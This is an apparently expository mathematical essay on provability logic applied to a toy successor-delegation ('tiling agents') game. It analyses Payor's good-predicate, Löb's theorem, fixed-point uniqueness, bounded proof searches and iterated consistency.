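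Payor's sketch omits step 2. Payor writes that each successor Y of X is provably safe "by specializing the proof" that X is safe, but this gives only step 3, a proof that Y is safe *if* X accepts it. To remove the "if", T must also prove that X accepts Y. T can do this when X is an ordinary program, because acceptance is a run that halts, and T can carry out this reasoning in general form. The course notes *Second Incompleteness Theorem* obtain D3 in the same way, by formalising within the theory the proof that the theory proves every true sentence of this existential kind.

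The step can fail for programs that consult an oracle about what T proves, which cousin_it's version of the game allows. We can build an example from two programs, U and V:

- V accepts nobody, and says yes to chocolate if and only if T is consistent.
- U says yes to chocolate, and accepts V (and no other program) if and only if T is consistent.

T proves that U is directly safe, since U accepts V only when V says yes. G(V) amounts to the consistency of T, so T does not prove it. But T is consistent, so U accepts V even though V is not provably good, and G(U) is therefore false. The direct agent accepts U, while the G-agent rejects it although it is harmless. The G-agent rejects U because U acts on the absence of a proof, and T cannot verify that absence. An ordinary program could not behave like U, because its search for a contradiction would never end.

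Payor works with bots defined by sentences, and one such sentence is "T is consistent". Payor's claim therefore has to be restricted to bots whose acceptances T can verify, and with that restriction it is correct. The posts on the game do not discuss this example. From here on, we consider only ordinary programs.

### The direct agent as a successor

The G-agent also accepts the direct agent, A. This follows from K. The result just proved does not apply, because T does not prove that A is directly safe. T proves that A says yes to chocolate and, from A's source code, that A accepts Y only if □Safe(Y). By K, □Safe(Y) implies □G(Y). So T proves that A says yes to chocolate and that every program A accepts is provably good, which is G(A).

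Although B accepts the direct agent, the direct agent rejects B. As the previous section showed, the direct agent rejects every program that T proves will accept whatever T proves safe. B is such a program because T proves K.

The following table shows which of the three programs accept which.

| Program in control | Accepts Q? | Accepts A? | Accepts B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q (exact copies only) | yes | no | no |
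| A (direct agent) | yes | no | no |
| B (G-agent) | yes | yes | yes |

A chain of programs can lose the ability to delegate. If B hands over to A, no later program in the chain can be a copy of A or B, because neither A nor the programs that T proves safe accept such copies. This does not count against B under the definition of G, because a program with few possible successors is as good as one with many, provided that all of them meet the condition. A designer who wanted the line of capable successors to continue would have to add that requirement separately.

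### Giles's nested proofs

Payor says that the idea is not new and credits Giles, who described it in August 2012 in a comment under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. Giles was working with Fallenstein's doubling game. A program p is "quasi-safe" if all of the following hold:

- p does not self-destruct after 0 time steps.
- PA proves that p does not self-destruct after 1 time step.
- PA proves that PA proves that p does not self-destruct after 2 time steps.

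The list continues without end, so in our notation, □ⁿ(p does not self-destruct after n steps) must hold for every n. Giles warned that the numbering might be off by one. Giles also claimed that an outsider with a proof system stronger than PA can show that quasi-safe programs never self-destruct, and that there is a quasi-safe program that accepts the provably quasi-safe programs. Giles asked whether to write this up or whether the idea was confused, and Fallenstein replied that it sounded as if it could work and asked for the details.

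To see the connection with G, we can replace G inside the box by what it stands for, and repeat. G(X) then requires:

- X says yes to chocolate.
- For every Y that X accepts, □(Y says yes to chocolate).
- For every Y that X accepts, □(for every Z that Y accepts, □(Z says yes to chocolate)).

Each further handover adds a box, as each further step does in Giles's list. The diagonal lemma condenses this endless list into a single formula.

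In the unrolled form of G, "for every Y that X accepts" stands outside the first box, so T has to prove something only about programs that X actually accepts. In Giles's list, by contrast, the box covers the whole claim about p. If a time step were a handover, the second line of that list would require PA to prove that p never accepts a program that self-destructs at once. No program that accepts whatever PA proves quasi-safe could meet that condition, because PA would again have to prove its own consistency.

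Giles avoids this because a time step in the comment can also be a single step of computation. A program can read only a limited amount of input in n steps of computation, so a finite calculation decides whether it self-destructs by then. This also explains why Giles's program can certify itself. If it accepts q at step k, it has found a proof that q is quasi-safe, and so a proof of the line of q's list for the remaining n − k steps. That line has n − k boxes, and the proof of it adds one more. Accepting q took at least one step, so the total of n − k + 1 is at most the n boxes that the program's own list allows.

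Giles did not write out this argument, but it supports the second claim. It also shows that quasi-safety and G are not equivalent properties. If PA is sound, every safe program is quasi-safe, because each line of its list is a true finite calculation that PA can carry out, though it is hard for PA to prove the whole list at once. But G(X) can be false for a safe program X if X accepts a safe successor that T cannot prove good.

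### Wei Dai's rule

cousin_it's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reports a rule that Wei Dai proposed by email in 2017. The rule gets the same result through self-reference in the program's code. The program, W, always says yes to chocolate. It accepts a program Y if and only if PA proves both that Y says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts only programs that W accepts.

W obviously accepts its own copy, since W says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that W accepts. The formula G does not appear anywhere in the rule. To find the connection, let F(Y) be the statement that W looks for a proof of, with T as its theory:

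F(Y) ↔ Y says yes to chocolate, and W accepts every Z that Y accepts.

T can read W's source code, so it proves that W accepts Z if and only if □F(Z). Putting □F(Z) in place of "W accepts Z" gives

F(Y) ↔ Y says yes to chocolate, and □F(Z) holds for every Z that Y accepts.

This is the equation for G with a different letter. As the next section shows, T proves that any two formulas satisfying the equation are equivalent, so W and B accept the same programs. They differ in where the self-reference is, which for B is the formula it uses and for W is the program itself. cousin_it does not mention this connection, which takes only the substitution above.

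An earlier form of the rule appeared in 2012, in the discussion under Fallenstein's post. Wei Dai's program AI_Q2(n) examines the theorems of PA(n), the nth theory in Fallenstein's sequence, up to a limit that grows with n. It doubles down on p if it finds a theorem that, for every program q, (1) p does not self-destruct when shown q, and (2) if p doubles down on q, then AI_Q2(m) also doubles down on q for some m. Because m can be larger than n, a program can accept a more powerful version of itself. According to Wei Dai's comment, AI_Q2(3) should double down on AI_Q2(4), and the proof only has to take m = 4.

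The same substitution works here because some AI_Q2(m) doubles down on q exactly when one of the theories PA(m) proves the required statement about q, that is, when their union, PA(ω), proves it. So the statement satisfies the equation for G with PA(ω) as T and "never self-destructs" in place of "says yes to chocolate". A commenter asked whether letting the theory vary with n gained anything. Wei Dai agreed that it perhaps gave only an illusion of self-improvement, because the program can never go beyond PA(ω).

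Fallenstein suspected at the time that Giles's and Wei Dai's proposals were closely related, and objected to Wei Dai's, though without much confidence. The objection was that a system that wants a better successor seems to limit itself needlessly if it requires the successor to do only what the system itself would do.

Payor's definition imposes the same restriction, even though it does not compare the successor with the agent. If B accepts Y and T is sound, then G(Y) is true, so every program that Y accepts is provably good, and B would accept it too. A successor may find proofs sooner than B, but it cannot accept a program that B would reject.

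### Payor's explanation and its limits

Payor explains why the new definition works in terms of proof length. The direct agent looks for one proof of fixed length that all future proofs, of any length, are trustworthy. Payor conjectures that this always fails, because a finite proof can show only that proofs up to some finite size are trustworthy. The G-agent needs a fixed-length proof only of the weaker claim that each successor it accepts will come with its own proof of goodness, however long. Payor describes this as proving that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of proving safety directly.

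In support of this, Payor points out that Löb's theorem requires a single proof covering every possible proof of φ, and that a separate proof for each length would not be enough. Indeed, for each number k, T proves "if φ has a proof of length at most k, then φ", because it can check the finitely many proofs up to that length. If one of them proves φ, then T proves φ, and if none does, the condition is false. T proves each of these statements without paradox, and Löb's theorem applies only to the single statement that covers all lengths. Payor admits having no clear explanation of why the difference in length matters so much.

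The derivation of G(B) does not use proof length, however. Line 3 is trivial because the test in B's code, □G(Y), exactly matches the condition in the definition of G. Payor sees this as a weakness and calls the change "quite brittle" and specific to the problem, though Payor expects it to adapt to the standard versions of the tiling problem. The change worked because it added a layer of provability just before a point where the successor searches for a proof. The agent could be allowed to nest any number of boxes, but Payor expects that to create other difficulties. Payor would prefer a theory that tracks proof lengths or levels of trust by itself, perhaps along the lines of Fallenstein's constant K, so that nobody has to place the extra box by hand.

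Payor hopes that "prove that a proof will exist" is a broad principle, and that its success here is not merely due to the successor searching for proofs in the same way as the agent. The self-acceptance proof does not support this hope, because it depends on that match. B's acceptance of the direct agent, A, is better evidence, because A runs a different test. But that result depends on K, which we proved with Löb's theorem. On a personal website, Payor mentions working on models of proof that do not admit Löb's theorem. If a formula like G could be constructed in such a model, B would still accept its copy, but we would need a new proof that B accepts A.

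## Which successors count as copies

B can prove that its copy is good because the test in B's code matches the condition in the definition of G. The match is trivial for an exact copy, but a successor worth building will differ from B in some way, and because of that difference its test may no longer match the condition.

### Agents built on different solutions

The diagonal lemma gives a formula G that satisfies the equation for the good-predicate, but it does not rule out other solutions. A commenter under *Working through a small tiling result* objected that such fixed-point equations typically have infinitely many solutions, so two designers might construct the predicate differently and get agents that accept their own copies but reject each other. The commenter compared this to programs that recognise only their own source code. Payor replied that G mentions itself only in quotation,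 so it can be constructed. The commenter then withdrew the objection, because by Löb's theorem all versions of the predicate are provably equivalent.

Payor's reply shows that a solution exists, but self-reference in quotation does not make the solution unique. Take the condition

D ↔ "D has more than 100 symbols".

The sentence "7 × 8 = 54" satisfies it because both sides are false, and any theorem of T with 200 symbols satisfies it because both sides are true. The equation for G is different because G appears in it only inside □, and □ does not distinguish sentences that T proves equivalent.

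The commenter did not write out the proof, which is short. Let G and G′ be two formulas that T proves to satisfy the equation, and let E be the sentence "for every program X, G(X) ↔ G′(X)".

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □E → □(G(Y) ↔ G′(Y)), for every Y | a general statement implies its instances; D1 and D2 |
| 2 | □E → (□G(Y) ↔ □G′(Y)), for every Y | line 1 and D2 |
| 3 | □E → (G(X) ↔ G′(X)), for every X | line 2 and the equations for G and G′ |
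| 4 | □E → E | line 3 |
| 5 | E | Löb's theorem |

T proves E, so it also proves □E, and line 2 then gives □G(Y) ↔ □G′(Y) for every Y. T therefore proves that an agent built on G′ accepts exactly the programs that B accepts, so each agent accepts the other.

E has to cover all programs at once, because whether G(X) holds depends on the successors of X. Knowing that G and G′ provably agree about X alone would not help.

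Both formulas must also use the same notion of provability, or two notions that T proves equivalent. If G′ uses a different box, □′, and T proves □φ ↔ □′φ for every sentence φ, we can replace □′ with □ in the equation for G′, and the proof still works. This covers a box that uses a different numbering of formulas, or a different but equivalent set of inference rules. T must prove the equivalence, and its truth alone is not enough. Rosser's box and the ordinary box hold of the same sentences when T is consistent, but T proves that ⊥ is not provable in Rosser's sense. If T also proved the two boxes equivalent, it would prove its own consistency, which a consistent T cannot do.

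### The de Jongh–Sambin theorem

The proof above is a case of the fixed-point theorem for GL, a general result about self-reference inside boxes. GL is the logic of sentences built from letters, connectives and □, and Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved the theorem independently. The theorem gives the explicit solutions mentioned in the previous section and also shows that any two solutions to the same equation are provably equivalent. Gödel's equation p ↔ ¬□p, which Arbital works through, has the solution ¬□⊥, so every sentence provably equivalent to its own unprovability is provably equivalent to the consistency of T.

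GL has no quantifiers, so it does not cover G. Montagna (1984), in *The Predicate Modal Logic of Provability*, worked out how much of the theorem survives when we add quantifiers to GL. Explicit solutions can fail to exist. Montagna's example is

B ↔ for every u there is a v such that □(B → P(u, v)),

where P is an arbitrary two-place relation and B stands for a sentence, not for the G-agent. In a model that Montagna constructs, a solution would have to be true at exactly the even-numbered points. But a sentence of the quantified logic is true there either at finitely many points or at all but finitely many.

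Montagna proves that solutions are still unique by applying Löb's theorem to the statement that two solutions agree for all values of their variables, as in the table above for E. Montagna also notes that such equations always have solutions in arithmetic. So the equation for G determines one property up to provable equivalence, although we may be unable to write that property using only boxes and quantifiers.

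*Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics* (Iwata and Kurahashi, 2019) shows that several extensions of Montagna's logic also lack explicit solutions. It proves the full theorem for a logic with the axiom □ⁿ⁺¹⊥, but this axiom is false when □ means provability in a sound theory, so the result does not help with G.

The table uses D3 only through Löb's theorem, which fits the finding in *Cyclic Henkin Logic* (2021) that uniqueness also holds for certain provability predicates that obey Löb's theorem but not D3. The step from line 4 to line 5 needs Löb's theorem. If Payor found a model of proof that avoids the theorem, the commenter's objection would need a new answer.

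### Rewritten code

To decide which other programs B accepts, we can restate its test. By the equation for G, T proves G(Y) if and only if it proves both that Y says yes to chocolate and that

for every Z, if Y accepts Z, then □G(Z).

We call this second statement, that Y accepts only programs that B accepts, the inclusion condition. All the successors below say yes to chocolate, so only the inclusion condition is in doubt.

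Suppose a programmer rewrites B in another language, or changes the order of its proof search, and T proves the new program equivalent to B. Then T proves that if the new program accepts Z, so does B, and hence □G(Z). This is the inclusion condition, so B accepts the new program.

The proof uses only one direction of the equivalence. B therefore also accepts a stricter program, such as one that requires a proof of G(Z) and also rejects any Z with more than a million symbols of code. The rule of accepting only provable equivalents would reject this successor.

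### Longer proof searches

Real programs cannot search forever. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof in T of at most k symbols, and let Bₖ be the agent that accepts Z if and only if □ₖG(Z). G is still defined with the unbounded □. Bₖ always halts, since there are only finitely many proofs to check.

Let Bₘ be a successor with a larger bound, m. A proof of at most m symbols is still a proof, so T proves

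□ₘG(Z) → □G(Z), for every Z.

This is the inclusion condition for Bₘ, so T proves G(Bₘ). Bₖ must also find the proof within its own bound. The proof has to mention m but not the individual proofs that Bₘ might find, so its length grows with the number of digits in m. An agent limited to proofs of a million symbols could accept a successor whose limit is a number with thousands of digits, as long as the rest of the argument fits.

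The outcome is different if we put the bound into the definition as well:

Gₖ(X) ↔ X says yes to chocolate, and □ₖGₖ(Y) holds for every Y that X accepts.

An agent that tests □ₖGₖ(Y) still accepts its own copy if k is large enough, by the same tautology as before. Now consider a successor that tests □ₘGₖ(Y), with m much larger than k. Its inclusion condition is

□ₘGₖ(Z) → □ₖGₖ(Z), for every Z,

and this is false. To find a counterexample, let Z be a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts nobody, but whose source code contains an irrelevant comment so long that Z's code number takes more than k symbols to write. The sentence Gₖ(Z) contains that number, so it has no proof of k symbols or fewer, although it does have a longer one. If m is large enough for that proof, the successor accepts Z, and Gₖ is then false of the successor. A sound T does not prove a false sentence, so the agent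 rejects the successor.

With the bound, the solution is also no longer unique. In the uniqueness proof, line 2 turns a proof of G(Y) into a proof of G′(Y), which takes some extra symbols. This doesn't matter for □, but the new proof may be too long for □ₖ. In fact, we can construct another solution of the bounded equation by padding the formula with irrelevant clauses until it has more than k symbols. No proof of k symbols can end in this formula, so the padded predicate holds only of programs that say yes to chocolate and accept no successors. Gₖ, however, also holds of programs that accept simple, harmless successors, if k is reasonably large. So the commenter's original objection is correct for bounded definitions.

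### Handing over to a weaker theory

Let T′ be a theory that contains T, with its own box □′, good-predicate G′ and G-agent B′. For the direct agent, a handover from T′ to T required T′ to prove that T's theorems about safety are true. B′ accepts B under a much weaker condition, which is that T′ proves that it contains T:

□φ → □′φ, for every sentence φ.

If we obtain T′ by adding axioms to the list for T, T′ can normally prove this from the description of its own axioms.

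To show that B′ accepts B, let J be the statement "for every X, if G(X), then G′(X)". We argue in T′ and assume □′J and G(X) for some program X.

1. X says yes to chocolate, by the equation for G.
2. If X accepts Y, then □G(Y), by the same equation, and therefore □′G(Y), because T′ contains T.
3. Combining □′G(Y) with □′J gives □′G′(Y).
4. So X says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that are provably good in the sense of T′, which is G′(X).

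T′ therefore proves □′J → J, so it proves J by Löb's theorem and then □′J by D1. If B accepts a program Y, then □G(Y) holds, so □′G(Y) holds, and □′J gives □′G′(Y). T′ therefore proves that B accepts only programs that B′ would accept, so B′ accepts B.

The argument doesn't assume that T is sound or that T′ proves T consistent. The direct agent had to use a weaker theory for each successor, a pattern that *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* also describes. A G-agent can accept a successor with a weaker theory under less demanding conditions, and it can also accept a copy of itself with the same theory.

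### Handing over to a stronger theory

A G-agent cannot in general accept an agent with a stronger theory as its successor. Let T⁺ be T with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, which says that T is consistent, and let □⁺, G⁺ and B⁺ be its box, good-predicate and G-agent. Since T is sound, the new axiom is true, so T⁺ is also sound. B nevertheless rejects B⁺, although B⁺ accepts B by the argument just given.

To prove this, we need a program that B⁺ accepts and B does not. Let M be a program that says yes to chocolate. It accepts the refuser R if and only if it finds a proof of □⊥ in T, and it accepts no other program. Since □⊥ is false, T does not prove it, so M never accepts any program and is harmless.

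T proves that M accepts R if and only if □□⊥. The two good-predicates' requirements on M depend on when R can be proved good. T refutes G(R), so a proof of G(R) in T would make T inconsistent, and □G(R) is equivalent to □⊥. Likewise, □⁺G⁺(R) is equivalent to □⁺⊥. T⁺ proves a contradiction exactly when T proves that ¬□⊥ implies one, which is the same as T proving □⊥. So □⁺⊥ is equivalent to □□⊥.

| | G(M), for the theory T | G⁺(M), for the theory T⁺ |
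|---|---|---|
| If M accepts R, this must hold | □G(R), equivalent to □⊥ | □⁺G⁺(R), equivalent to □□⊥ |
| So the claim that M is good amounts to | □□⊥ → □⊥ | □□⊥ → □□⊥ |
| Does the theory prove the claim? | no | yes |

The claim in the right-hand column is a tautology. If T proved the claim in the left-hand column, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove □⊥. But T is sound, so it does not prove □⊥. So B⁺ accepts M, but □G(M) is false. By the equation for G, G(B⁺) is then false too. Because T is sound, it does not prove G(B⁺), so B rejects B⁺.

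Other additions to T cause the same disagreement, sometimes over a simpler program. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose the conjecture is true but T⁺ does not prove it, and consider a program that says yes to chocolate, searches for a counterexample, and accepts the refuser if it finds one. An agent whose theory is T plus the conjecture can prove that this program accepts no successor, so it accepts the program. B could accept it only if T proved "if there is a counterexample, then □⊥", which would mean that T⁺ proves the conjecture. B therefore rejects the program and also rejects the agent with the stronger theory, because that agent accepts a program that T cannot prove good.

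### Acting on a proof that a proof exists

Payor gives an example of a successor that B rejects although it uses the same theory and the same predicate. This program, which we call the double-box agent, says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if and only if it finds a proof in T that a proof of G(Y) exists. It tests □□G(Y) where B tests □G(Y), so its inclusion condition is

□□G(Y) → □G(Y), for every Y.

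If Y is the refuser, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥, because T refutes G(R). As with M, Löb's theorem shows that a sound T does not prove this implication, so B rejects the double-box agent.

The rejection looks odd from outside, because the double-box agent gives the same answers as B. If T proves G(Y), then by D1 it also proves □G(Y). Conversely, if T proves □G(Y), then □G(Y) is true because T is sound, so T proves G(Y). G is therefore true of the double-box agent, unlike B⁺, and the only obstacle is that T cannot prove it. Since the double-box agent answers as B does, it accepts B and rejects its own copy.

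Payor takes the example to show that the new definition does not let the agent trust its own theory, and adds that a bounded amount of trust would be enough here. One way to supply it is to use a theory T* that adds to T the axiom □□φ → □φ for every sentence φ. T* proves that the double-box agent for T accepts a program Y only if □G(Y). By the argument for weaker theories, T* also proves that these programs are good in its own sense, so the G-agent of T* accepts the double-box agent for T. But if T* is sound, its G-agent rejects the double-box agent for T*, by the same calculation with the refuser. Writing two boxes into the definition of G also only moves the problem, because an agent that tests with two boxes would then accept its copy but reject a successor that tests with three.

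### Why Löb's theorem needs short proofs

Payor calls the single proof that covers proofs of every length "implicit proof compression". According to Payor, Löb's theorem fails for a family of separate proofs, one for each number k, that prove □ₖP → P in at most k + 1 symbols.

Montagna makes a closely related observation, without the limit of k + 1 symbols. For every sentence φ, including false ones, PA proves

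for every x, □("x codes a proof of φ" → φ).

If we move the quantifier inside the box, we get □(□φ → φ), which PA proves only if it proves φ.

Repeating the proof of Löb's theorem with a bound on each box shows where the family falls short. For any number j, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Lⱼ such that T proves Lⱼ ↔ (□ⱼLⱼ → P).

1. Suppose that Lⱼ has a proof of at most j symbols. The opening steps of Löb's argument turn it into a proof of P with at most k symbols, for some k larger than j.
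2. The statement □ₖP → P then gives P. So T proves □ⱼLⱼ → P, which is equivalent to Lⱼ.
3. To conclude that P holds, we need □ⱼLⱼ. The proof of Lⱼ that we have just constructed must therefore have at most j symbols.

That proof contains the proof of □ₖP → P. If the inner proof takes about k symbols, as Payor's formula allows, the whole proof has more than j symbols and we cannot complete step 3. A single proof that covers every k has a fixed length, apart from the symbols needed to write down a particular k, so it fits within j symbols once j is large. The theorem therefore works when the proofs of the trust statements are much shorter than the proofs those statements are about.

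The same calculation applies to a direct agent whose search stops at k symbols. A proof that this agent is safe yields □ₖSafe(R) → Safe(R). If k is large and the safety proof is much shorter than k, we can complete all three steps and derive Safe(R), which is false. The calculation does not rule out a safety proof of roughly k symbols or more, but the agent might not be able to find one within its limit. By contrast, the length of the proof that Bₖ is good grows only with the number of digits in k.

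### Critch's bounded version of the theorem

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proof searches. Critch first replaces the three derivability conditions with versions that track proof length. These use a constant c and a function ℰ, where ℰ(k) bounds the number of symbols needed to prove that a given k-symbol proof exists.

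| Condition | Version with lengths |
|---|---|
| D1 | If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then □ₖφ has a proof of at most ℰ(k) symbols. |
| D2 | T proves □ₐ(φ → ψ) → (□ᵦφ → □ₐ₊ᵦ₊꜀ψ), for all lengths a and b. |
| D3 | T proves □ₖφ → □ₙ□ₖφ, with n = ℰ(k). |

The constant c does not depend on the length of φ or ψ, because Critch's proof system allows abbreviations for long expressions.

Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k and a computable function f that sets the length of the search. Suppose that T proves, in a single proof for all k,

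if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).

Then, if f grows fast enough, there is a threshold beyond which p(k) holds for every k, and T proves this. Fast enough means that, for every constant d, f(k) eventually exceeds every constant multiple of ℰ(d log k). The logarithm comes from the length of k in binary, since we have to write k out when we apply the general proof to a particular k. Critch expects ℰ(k) to be roughly proportional to k in proof systems designed for easy checking. In such a system, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k, so a search of k symbols is more than enough.

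Critch's theorem applies to the bounded good-predicate Gₖ and the program Q, which accepts only exact copies of itself. For Q, the equation reduces to Gₖ(Q) ↔ □ₖGₖ(Q), and T proves this for all k at once. T therefore proves Gₖ(Q) for every k above some threshold. The proof for a particular k takes a fixed number of symbols plus about log k more. For large k, this fits within the limit of k symbols, so an agent that tests □ₖGₖ(Y) accepts Q.

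Critch's own application is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. Two copies cooperate when k is large, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists to predict the outcome, and says that all of them either got it wrong or gave an invalid argument.

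The theorem does not specify how large k has to be. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a proof of □P → P with k symbols. With an explicit polynomial bound for a standard system, we could calculate a sufficient proof length instead of knowing only that a proof exists. Levine also says that the "internal domination" required by Critch's theorem still has to be established for a specific system. This means showing that T itself can prove the comparisons between the growth of several functions that the theorem's proof uses.

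*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, poses the broader problem of extending the bounded theorem to a full provability logic that tracks the proof length for every box. This is close to the theory Payor hopes for.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a proof system for programs that act on proofs and checks its results with the proof assistant Lean. The system is Peano arithmetic with an added axiom about the two possible actions. As the paper notes, this system can prove that a given bounded search fails, but the proof may be longer than the search's limit. If the system is consistent, it can never prove that a sentence has no proof of any length.

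A successor of the G-agent may therefore act on a failed search if the search is bounded. The program U from the previous section accepts its harmless successor V only if T is consistent, and B rejects U because T cannot prove that V is good. Suppose U and V instead check only that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most k symbols. T can prove the result of this check because there are only finitely many candidate proofs. T then proves that both programs are good, and B accepts the bounded version of U. An agent whose own search also stops at k symbols might still reject it, because the proof that it is good may be longer than that.

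## What acceptance guarantees, and what the agent cannot prove

When the G-agent B accepts a program Y, T has proved G(Y). Apart from its first clause, G(Y) states only that further proofs exist, and Y's descendants will say yes to chocolate only if those proofs can be believed. *Working through a small tiling result* shows that a good program is directly safe if T is sound. Each successor is provably good, so by soundness it is good, so its own successors are provably good, and so on along the chain.

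This argument needs less than soundness. For chains of at most n programs, the single iterated consistency statement ¬□ⁿ⁻¹⊥ is enough, and for the G-agent no weaker assumption is enough. The posts on the chocolate game do not state this result, but it follows from the definitions in a few lines, as do the other results derived in this section.

### A deadline for the chocolate question

A program can fail to say yes to chocolate by saying no or by running forever. T can prove that a program said no, but it may not be able to prove that a program runs forever. Take any program H, and let Y be a program that accepts nobody and says yes to chocolate once H has halted. Then G(Y) amounts to "H halts", so B accepts Y if T proves that H halts. A consistent theory can prove that H halts even if it never does, in which case B's immediate successor never says yes.

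We therefore give every program a fixed number of steps to answer the chocolate question, and count a failure to answer in time as a refusal. T can then verify every refusal. The other question has no deadline, so a program may still search for any number of steps before it accepts a successor.

### From goodness to n steps of safety

With the deadline in place, T proves the following for each n ≥ 1:

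(G(X) and ¬□ⁿ⁻¹⊥) → Safeₙ(X), for every X.

For n = 1 the consistency condition holds trivially, because □⁰⊥ is ⊥. Safe₁(X) means that X says yes to chocolate, which is the first clause of G(X).

For n = 2, suppose G(X) holds and X accepts a program Y that refuses chocolate. From G(X) we get □G(Y). T can also prove that Y refuses, which gives □¬G(Y), and the two together give □⊥. So if T is consistent, every program that X accepts also accepts chocolate.

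For n = 3, suppose that G(X) holds, X accepts Y, Y accepts Z, and Z refuses. We argue in T.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □G(Y) | G(X), and X accepts Y |
| 2 | □(Y accepts Z) | T can check the run in which Y accepted Z |
| 3 | □□G(Z) | lines 1 and 2, with the equation for G inside the box |
| 4 | □□¬G(Z) | Z's refusal is a finite run; D3 |
| 5 | □□⊥ | lines 3 and 4 |

To rule out line 5, we need to assume ¬□□⊥, which is stronger than assuming that T is consistent. The formula □□⊥ means that T proves its own inconsistency, and a consistent theory can do that if it is unsound.

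Longer chains work the same way. Each further link adds a box in front of the claim that the next program is good, so if the nth program refuses, we have both □ⁿ⁻¹G and □ⁿ⁻¹¬G for that program, and therefore □ⁿ⁻¹⊥. If the refusal comes earlier, at step k, we get □ᵏ⁻¹⊥, which implies □ⁿ⁻¹⊥ by D3.

Payor suspects that allowing the agent any amount of proof nesting would be like assuming a finite number of levels of soundness. For the existing definition, the derivation above shows that each additional handover requires one more level of consistency.

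### The bound is exact for the G-agent

T proves G(B), so the result above gives ¬□ⁿ⁻¹⊥ → Safeₙ(B). The converse also holds. To prove it, we need bad programs that B would accept if T had the corresponding defect.

Let Y₁ be the refuser. Let Y₂ say yes to chocolate and accept only Y₁, let Y₃ say yes and accept only Y₂, and so on. Each program in the series looks respectable for one step longer than the one before, and then the chain ends in a refusal. The equation for G gives:

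- G(Y₁) is equivalent to ⊥, because Y₁ refuses chocolate.
- G(Y₂) is equivalent to □G(Y₁), and so to □⊥.
- G(Y₃) is equivalent to □G(Y₂), and so to □□⊥.

In general, G(Yₖ) is equivalent to □ᵏ⁻¹⊥. B accepts Yₖ if and only if □G(Yₖ), so it accepts Yₖ if and only if □ᵏ⊥.

Now suppose that □ⁿ⁻¹⊥ holds for some n ≥ 2. Then B accepts Yₙ₋₁, and the chain from B through Yₙ₋₁ down to Y₁ has n programs and ends in a refusal. So Safeₙ(B) is false. Combining the two directions, T proves

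Safeₙ(B) ↔ ¬□ⁿ⁻¹⊥, for each n ≥ 1.

B is therefore directly safe if and only if all the iterated consistency statements are true. If T is sound, they are.

### Truth at levels

We can evaluate sentences built only from ⊥, the connectives and □ using a table whose columns, called levels, are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. ⊥ is false at every level, and the connectives work as usual within each level. □φ is true at level j if and only if φ is true at all levels below j.

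There are no levels below 0, so every sentence of the form □φ is true at level 0. In particular, □⊥ is true at level 0, but it is false at every other level. □□⊥ is true only at levels 0 and 1, and in general □ⁿ⊥ is true at exactly the first n levels.

| Sentence | Equivalent to | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(Y₁) | ⊥ | false | false | false | false |
| G(Y₂) | □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
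| G(Y₃) | □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| G(B) | a tautology | true | true | true | true |
| Safe₂(B) | ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| Safe₃(B) | ¬□□⊥ | false | false | true | true |
| Safe₄(B) | ¬□□□⊥ | false | false | false | true |

At level j, □ʲ⁺¹⊥ is true and □ʲ⊥ is false. So at level 0, T is inconsistent, and at level 1, T is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. If T is sound, it is at none of these levels, because every □ⁿ⊥ is false. The actual truth value of a sentence is then the value its row settles on as the levels increase. For instance, G(Y₃) is false and Safe₄(B) is true.

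The levels are a special case of the possible-worlds models that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes for GL. In such a model, □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it. The general theory uses branching trees, but sentences without letters need only a single line of worlds. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use models of this kind to work out how programs that act on proofs play against each other. Two of them wrote a computer program that does the calculation.

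The method also handles self-reference. The program Q, which accepts only exact copies of itself, satisfies G(Q) ↔ □G(Q). At level 0, □G(Q) is true, so G(Q) is true. At each higher level, □G(Q) is true because G(Q) is true at every level below, so G(Q) is true there too. The value at each level depends only on the values below it, so the equation determines G(Q) at every level. Arbital gives a similar procedure for solving any such equation in one letter, with the solution written as a combination of the sentences □ⁿ⊥.

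### Why provable means true at every level

If T is sound, it proves a sentence of this kind if and only if the sentence is true at every level. The proof uses a normal form theorem, which Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, counts among the oldest results of provability logic. By this theorem, every sentence built from ⊥, the connectives and □ is provably equivalent to a Boolean combination of sentences □ⁿ⊥. The two sentences also have the same values in the table.

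Suppose that φ is true at every level, and let N be the largest number of boxes in any □ⁿ⊥ in its normal form. T proves that the sentences □ⁿ⊥ get weaker as n increases, so it proves that one of these cases holds:

- for some j below N, □ʲ⁺¹⊥ is true and □ʲ⊥ is false, as at level j;
- □ᴺ⊥ is false, as at level N.

Each case determines the truth value of every □ⁿ⊥ in the normal form, and therefore the truth value of φ. Since φ is true in every case, T proves φ.

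For the other direction, suppose that φ is false at level j. Then T proves that if □ʲ⁺¹⊥ is true and □ʲ⊥ is false, φ is false. If T also proved φ, it would prove □ʲ⁺¹⊥ → □ʲ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would prove □ʲ⊥. But T is sound, so it does not prove □ʲ⊥ and therefore does not prove φ.

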